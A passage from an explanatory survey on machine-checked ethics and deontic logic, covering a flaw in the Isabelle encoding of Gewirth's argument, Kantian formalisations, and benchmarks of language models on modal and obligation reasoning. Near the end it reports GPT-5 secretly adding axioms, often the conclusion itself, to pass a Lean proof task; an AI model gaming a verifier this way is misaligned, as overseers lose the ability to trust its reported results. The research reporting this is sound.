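They used Nitpick to check consistency as they added premises. At first it found models with one world. Once they added that freedom and well-being are possible but not guaranteed, a model needed two worlds, and Nitpick found one. Another model finder, Nunchaku, had failed to find a model even for the logic without Gewirth's premises, but Nitpick succeeded. Nitpick also found countermodels to two forms of modal collapse in the logic itself, p → □ₐp and p → Oᵢp.

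### A premise that proves too much

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the premise about goodness as the weakest they could find, because few things are good a priori. But the premise puts this requirement inside the conditional obligation, which makes it much stronger than it looks. Let q be any proposition that could be true or false:

1. q is obligatory given "q is a priori good for me", by the premise.
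2. So some world makes both q and "q is a priori good for me" true, by conditions 1 and 2. Otherwise q would be equivalent to a contradiction in that context.
3. "q is a priori good for me" is true at every world or at none, so it is true at every world.
4. So Oᵢq, by the same detachment as before.

The same reasoning gives Oᵢ¬q. For example, the axioms imply both that nobody ought to interfere with my freedom and that somebody ought to. They also imply that every individual in the model has a right to freedom and well-being, whether or not it is an agent. The proof printed in *Theory GewirthArgument* relies on this effect to derive that something is a priori good for me from the fact that my freedom and well-being are possible. It never uses the earlier steps "I act for a purpose" and "this purpose is good for me".

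Nitpick's consistency checks could not reveal the problem because these opposite duties are consistent in this logic. The five conditions even allow a model where everything possible in a context is obligatory in that context.

Moving the requirement outside the obligation repairs the premise: if q is possible and a priori good for someone, then q is obligatory. The proof then depends on agency, as Gewirth intended. If I am an agent from one viewpoint, I am an agent from every viewpoint, so by steps 2 to 4 of the argument my freedom and well-being are a priori good for me. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

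A small model shows that the repaired premises don't imply a duty to interfere. It has one viewpoint, one agent and two worlds, w1 and w2. From each world, both worlds are potentially available, but only that world itself is actually open. The agent has freedom and well-being only at w1, and these are the agent's only purpose and only good. The only duty is to avoid w2. In this model, the agent has a right to freedom and well-being, and nobody has a duty to interfere with it.

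### What the proof establishes

The machine proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises in this logic, but not that the premises are true or that the formulas mean what their authors intended.

Even after the repair, a critic can reject several premises. Someone in a permanent coma was once an agent, so agency may not be essential. Illness can make well-being impossible without anyone interfering. The illness objection can be avoided with a one-way premise that interference makes q actually impossible. This premise is enough for the proof if we also assume that interference is possible.

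The meaning of interference also depends on which axiom □ₐ obeys. *Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2016) describes the 1996 version, in which av(w) always contains w, so □ₐ obeys T and I don't have my freedom if someone interferes with it. In *Theory CJDDLplus*, the part of the encoding that defines the logic, □ₐ obeys only D, so I could have my freedom while someone successfully interferes with it.

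The step from a necessary good to a right also remains disputed. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use the same operator, Oᵢ, for what I ought to have, given my purposes, and for what others ought not to do. The operator doesn't record whose standard applies or who has the duty, so the formal proof can't refute the objection that "must" and "may" express different standards. The proof would therefore constrain an AI system only if the system accepted the disputed premises and acted on what they imply. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present their work as a first step towards assessing Kornai's proposal, and plan to test the theory in virtual agents.

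### Formalising Kant

Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from agency alone. Two projects based on Kant instead start from his categorical imperative and apply it to cases. The imperative tells us to act only on maxims that we could will everyone to follow.

In *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), Lavanya Singh adds Kant's categorical imperative to Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. Singh uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, which forbids a maxim if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone followed the maxim. For example, making a false promise to get a loan fails this test, because lenders would stop believing promises.

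Singh tests whether the system has properties that Kantians expect, such as never producing contradictory duties, and applies it to dilemmas about lying. The test for contradictory duties would have exposed the faulty premise in the Gewirth encoding. But Singh's system keeps conditions 2, 4 and 5, so Kjos-Hanssen's derivation applies to it too.

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim (2018) use quantified modal logic, where ◊ marks what an agent can rationally believe. They treat a plan as a conditional of the form "if certain reasons apply to me, I act in a certain way". The plan passes if I can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons acts on them and that the reasons still apply to me. Suppose I plan to steal a watch because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would improve their security and I could no longer get away with it, so the plan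 fails.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller object that Hooker and Kim's approach would have to simplify Gewirth's theory considerably and would have trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which say what to do after a duty is breached. But testing a single plan doesn't require a theory of these obligations, so a simpler logic may be enough. Both Kantian systems also need facts that logic can't provide, such as how lenders or shops would respond if everyone followed the maxim.

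## Language models told which modal logic to follow

A theorem prover applies exactly the axioms its designer gives it, but a large language model has no list of axioms to edit. The designer can only describe a logic in the prompt, for example by stating that every world accesses at least one world, and then test whether the model's answers follow the description.

### One problem under two conditions

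Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, gave five language models pairs of problems with the same premises and the same conclusion. The two problems in a pair differ only in what the prompt states about the arrows between worlds, or about which objects exist at each world. The conclusion follows in one problem but not in the other. One pair uses this problem:

- Premise: at the current world, the signal is active and the alarm is sounding.
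- Conclusion: every world accessible from the current world accesses some world where the signal is active and the alarm is sounding.

If p stands for the premise, the conclusion is □◊p, so the problem is an instance of axiom B. The answer depends on the stated condition:

- If accessibility is reflexive and symmetric, the conclusion follows. Any world v that the current world accesses also accesses the current world, where p is true.
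- If accessibility is reflexive and transitive, it doesn't follow. In the two-world countermodel to axiom B from the discussion of necessity, p is true at w0, but w0 accesses w1, which accesses no world where p is true.

Other pairs favour the second condition. For example, □□q follows from □q if accessibility is transitive, but may not follow if accessibility is only reflexive and symmetric.

Half of the pairs concern objects. In one, the premise is that every object at the current world has a certain status at every accessible world, and the conclusion is that every object at every accessible world has that status there. The conclusion follows if no new objects can appear, because the premise then covers everything at the accessible worlds. Otherwise, a new object may lack the status.

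Two theorem provers determined the correct answers, using an embedding in higher-order logic like the one used for Gödel's argument. In Andrieu and Sileo's main set of 160 pairs, every "no" has a countermodel with two or three worlds, which a separate program checked. They never treated a failed proof search as evidence that a conclusion doesn't follow.

A model scores on a pair only if it gets both answers right. Random guessing would score 25%, and giving the same answer to both problems would score 0%. Each condition goes with "yes" as often as with "no", so a model that used only the condition would score 50%. In a broader set of 800 pairs, one condition is always stronger than the other, and the same shortcut would score 63.5%.

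### Scores with and without reasoning mode

The table gives the percentage of pairs in the main set that each model got right. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem at length before it answers. The other rows are for models that answered directly.

| Model | Pairs about arrows | Pairs about objects | All 160 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
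| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.2 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning mode | 91.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 |

Without reasoning mode, four of the five models scored below the 50% they could have reached by ignoring the formula. They usually gave the same answer to both problems in a pair. In the broader set, Flash changed its answer in only 6.4% of the pairs about arrows, so it got exactly one problem right in 368 of 400 pairs. Scoring each problem separately would have given it about 52% and hidden this failure.

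Most of the errors came from accepting conclusions that didn't follow. When the prompt stated only that accessibility was reflexive, Terra accepted every conclusion that followed but rejected only 28% of those that didn't. Sonnet's score instead reflects its failure to give a usable answer to at least one problem in more than a quarter of the pairs. When it gave usable answers to both problems, it got 89.7% of the pairs right.

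Reasoning mode raised Flash's score from 4.4% to 88.1% with the same prompts. On the broader set's pairs about arrows, Flash's score rose from 5.8% to 92.5%, and Luna's rose from 18.2% to 63.7% at a medium setting. Asking for a short explanation may help less. In an earlier trial with 50 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 30% when it had to explain its answers in at most five sentences, while Flash scored 86% in reasoning mode. One of GPT-4.1's explanations used reflexivity to justify a step that needs transitivity.

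### What the defaults mean for a duty governed by D

Andrieu and Sileo also left the conditions out of the prompts to find out which logic each model assumes by default. They asked every question in a positive and a negative form and compared the consistent answers with K, D, T, B, S4 and S5. K and T fit best, with agreement between 78% and 95%. The number of problems answered consistently ranged from 172 of 400 for Flash to 370 for Luna.

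Neither default suits a supervisor program that has to use D to reason about duty. The table shows what such a program should accept under each logic.

| The prompt states that | Logic | "Obligatory, so permitted" | "Obligatory, so done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | K | Reject | Reject |
| Every world accesses at least one world | D | Accept | Reject |
| Every world accesses itself | T | Accept | Accept |

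A model that defaults to K misses permissions that follow from duties, and one that defaults to T infers that the robot has reported its fault because it ought to. But the defaults did not reliably predict the models' errors once a prompt stated a condition. A designer therefore has to test the model with the actual prompt, and should include both inferences in the table. Andrieu and Sileo compared K with D and K with T, but not D with T, and their problems are about worlds rather than duties. A model might do better with duties, since it is well known that people neglect them, or it might be misled by what people normally do.

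The wording of the condition also affects scores. On 50 pairs, Terra scored 38% when the prompt used terms such as "reflexive", 6% when it defined those properties in words, and 44% when it gave the whole problem in a formal language for theorem provers. On the same three versions, Flash scored 6%, 10% and 24%, and GPT-4.1 scored 4%, 10% and 0%. Replacing a technical term with a plain definition can therefore make a model's answers worse.

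The study has other limits. It uses artificial English and one modality at a time, and each model answered each problem once. Flash was the only model to attempt the main set in reasoning mode. There is no human baseline because the aim was to test whether models follow stated rules.

### "Obligatory, so permitted"

Earlier tests checked whether models follow the basic laws of modal words at all. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on "if", "must" and "might". On inferences that everyone agrees are valid or invalid, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, answered 89.5% correctly without step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the models accepted that if the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be in both places.

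*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to duty. It used 640 one-premise problems about obligation and permission, and 480 about what is certain or possible given what someone knows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | All duty problems | All knowledge problems | "Obligatory, so permitted" | "Not permitted, so not obligatory" |
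|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 93.8 | 56.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4 | 84.8 | 38.3 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 76.0 | 38.3 | 86.7 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 93.3 |

The last two columns test axiom D and its contrapositive, which are logically equivalent, yet every model did better on the contrapositive. Some of the difference comes from the wording of the test. In one problem, the model must decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that it doesn't, on the grounds that a duty leaves no choice. The benchmark counts this as an error, but "can choose to" suggests that you may also refuse. Rules in a prompt should use "permitted" instead.

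All five models scored lower on duty than on knowledge, but the duty problems include three disputed patterns that the knowledge problems lack. On the eight patterns both sets share, GPT-4o averages 90.6% for duty and 93.8% for knowledge, and Llama 3.3 averages 91.7% for both. Adding one worked example of each pattern raised GPT-4o's overall duty score to 97.0%, although Ozeki and colleagues suspect such gains may come from matching the form of the examples.

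The content of a problem also affected the answers, even though only its form should matter. GPT-4o correctly answered 94.0% of the duty problems that fitted common sense, 87.3% of those with made-up words, and 72.3% of those that contradicted common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". All five models did best when the content fitted common sense, which is a problem for anyone who uses a model to apply unusual rules. The paper describes Phi-4 as an exception that did best on problems that contradicted common sense, but its detailed results give Phi-4 75.9% on those and 88.0% on problems that fitted common sense, so the summary has swapped the two figures.

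To find a breach of a conditional duty, a model must also infer which cases to check. If a guard must unlock the door when it is sunny, an auditor has to check what the guard did on sunny days and what the weather was when the guard did not unlock the door. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to illustrate typical errors. Six of the nine models chose the wrong cases, while gpt-oss-120b and two Qwen3 models chose correctly.

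### Free choice

"You may have cake or fruit" normally tells you that you may have cake. Philosophers call this inference free choice. It is not valid in SDL, because P(p ∨ q) requires only one acceptable world where p or q is true, and it might be a world where you have fruit and no cake. Adding free choice to SDL as an axiom would make everything permitted as soon as anything is:

1. Pp → P(p ∨ q), a theorem of K.
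2. P(p ∨ q) → Pq, by free choice.
3. Pp → Pq, from steps 1 and 2.

Anyone who wants free choice as a law must therefore give up step 1, and with it every logic in the cube. Alternatively, one can keep SDL and explain free choice as an inference listeners draw from the speaker's wording.

The benchmark by Ozeki and colleagues follows everyday judgment. It counts free choice as correct, and it counts step 1 and Ross's paradox (from "you must post the letter", infer "you must post it or burn it") as mistakes. A model that followed SDL perfectly would score zero on these three patterns. Without worked examples, the models rejected the inference in Ross's paradox anywhere from 10% of the time (Llama 3.3) to 67.5% (Phi-4).

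For the other two patterns, the paper's text reports that the models did well on free choice and badly on step 1, but its detailed table shows the reverse. The paper also gives an example in which GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 all accept "You may eat cake, so you may eat cake or cookies". According to the table, these three models never made that mistake with everyday content. The two labels are probably swapped in the table. If so, the models accepted free choice between 70% and 100% of the time.

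Holliday and colleagues found a similar inconsistency with "might". Many models inferred "John might clean his room and John might go to the lecture" from "John might clean his room or go to the lecture", but not from "John might clean his room or he might go to the lecture", even though most of them treated the two premises as equivalent.

### Strict logic or everyday meaning

The newest test, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026), used 200 problems covering ten patterns, including free choice and Ross's paradox. It compared four reasoning models (two versions of gpt-oss, Olmo 3.1 Think and a Qwen3 thinking model) with three non-reasoning ones (Llama 3.3, Olmo 3.1 Instruct and a Qwen3 instruct model).

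The researchers scored each model on cases where formal logic and everyday judgment disagree, from 1 if it always followed formal logic to −1 if it always followed everyday judgment. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, every model except Llama 3.3 scored close to 1. When it asked for everyday interpretation, no model scored below about −0.65, and both gpt-oss models stayed near 0. The researchers took the everyday answers from the literature in logic and linguistics and have not yet checked them against a large sample of people.

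So a designer who wants SDL's answer to Ross's paradox can probably get it by asking for formal logic. But all ten patterns have the same formal answer in D and T, so a perfect score would not show that a model can accept "obligatory, so permitted" and still reject "obligatory, so done".

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) extends the tests to "probably" and finds that many answers depend on the surface form of the question. Nobody has yet published tests of modal inference on the leading models released in late 2026. Flash's improvement in reasoning mode suggests that these models could do much better than the older ones, but nobody has shown whether they distinguish D from T.

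### Answering in words or translating for a prover

A designer can ask the model only to translate the rules and facts into formulas, and let a prover with a fixed logic draw the conclusions. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs on tasks from tax law, airline baggage rules, housing law and immigration appeals. In one, the model answered in words. In the other, it wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver ran it. The table gives GPT-5.1's scores on the hardest tasks.

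| Task | Answer in words | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax owed | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Housing law questions | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| Claims about tax law | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |

The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers. The other three use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each of the two possible answers. The margins of error are wide, about 8 to 19 points either way. Translation improved results on calculations and housing law but worsened them on claims about tax law. Other models show different patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on the amount of tax owed when it worked in words.

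Prolog programs more often failed to run and so gave no answer, while answers in words were more often wrong. A missing answer is usually the safer failure, because a supervisor program can pass the question to a person. However, many of the Prolog programs ran and gave wrong answers.

Prolog has no operator for obligation, so these tasks test whether a model can find and apply the right rule, not whether it follows a modal axiom. The second design has a clear advantage with a prover for D, which will never infer that the robot has reported its fault just because it ought to, however the prompt is worded. Any remaining errors must come from the translation.

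### Errors in translation

Dou and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. When the models calculated tax without examples, about half the errors came from wrongly encoding facts such as a person's filing status. For baggage fees, most errors were arithmetic. Programming bugs were a major cause only in immigration appeals.

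*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several language models could translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic, the logic that guided Pac-Man. The researchers compared the results with rules written by experts. The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, but only 59% to 81% of their rules, depending on the model and method, matched an expert's rule in both condition and conclusion. Some joined conditions with "and" where the code means "or".

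The models occasionally included duties the experts had left out, so some mismatches were not mistakes. Experts also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same copyright provisions. Working independently, the coders agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After settling on a shared vocabulary, they agreed on 26% to 53%.

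Small translation mistakes also matter. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists several from translations for the prover Vampire. A model may drop the word "every", invent a premise, or write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which the prover treats as unrelated.

A valid proof doesn't rule out any of these errors. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 problems into Lean and prove them. In a two-stage version of the test, the model first translated the problem and then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. Comparing the two stages showed that GPT-5 broke this rule by adding axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In more than half of the cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself.

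DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start. Comparing the stages can't reveal these errors. In another version of the test, where it wrote the translation and proof together, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. A second language model checking the translations missed the error.

For a supervisor program, the designer should keep the axioms for O in a file that the language model can't edit, and reject any new premise that doesn't come from the rules or the facts. Otherwise a model that has trouble finding a proof could add Op → p and bring back the error that D was chosen to avoid.

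The model still has to place the operators. As the data-protection example showed, "if the company has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase it" can become O(¬c → e), ¬c → Oe or O(e|¬c), and these lead to different advice. Free choice causes a similar problem. If a rule lets a customer choose a refund (r) or a replacement (s), the literal translation P(r ∨ s) doesn't imply that the customer may choose the refund, so the rule should become Pr ∧ Ps. Holliday and colleagues warn that translating for a prover doesn't automatically handle such meanings. A designer can catch this error by using the prover to check whether Pr follows from the translated rule.
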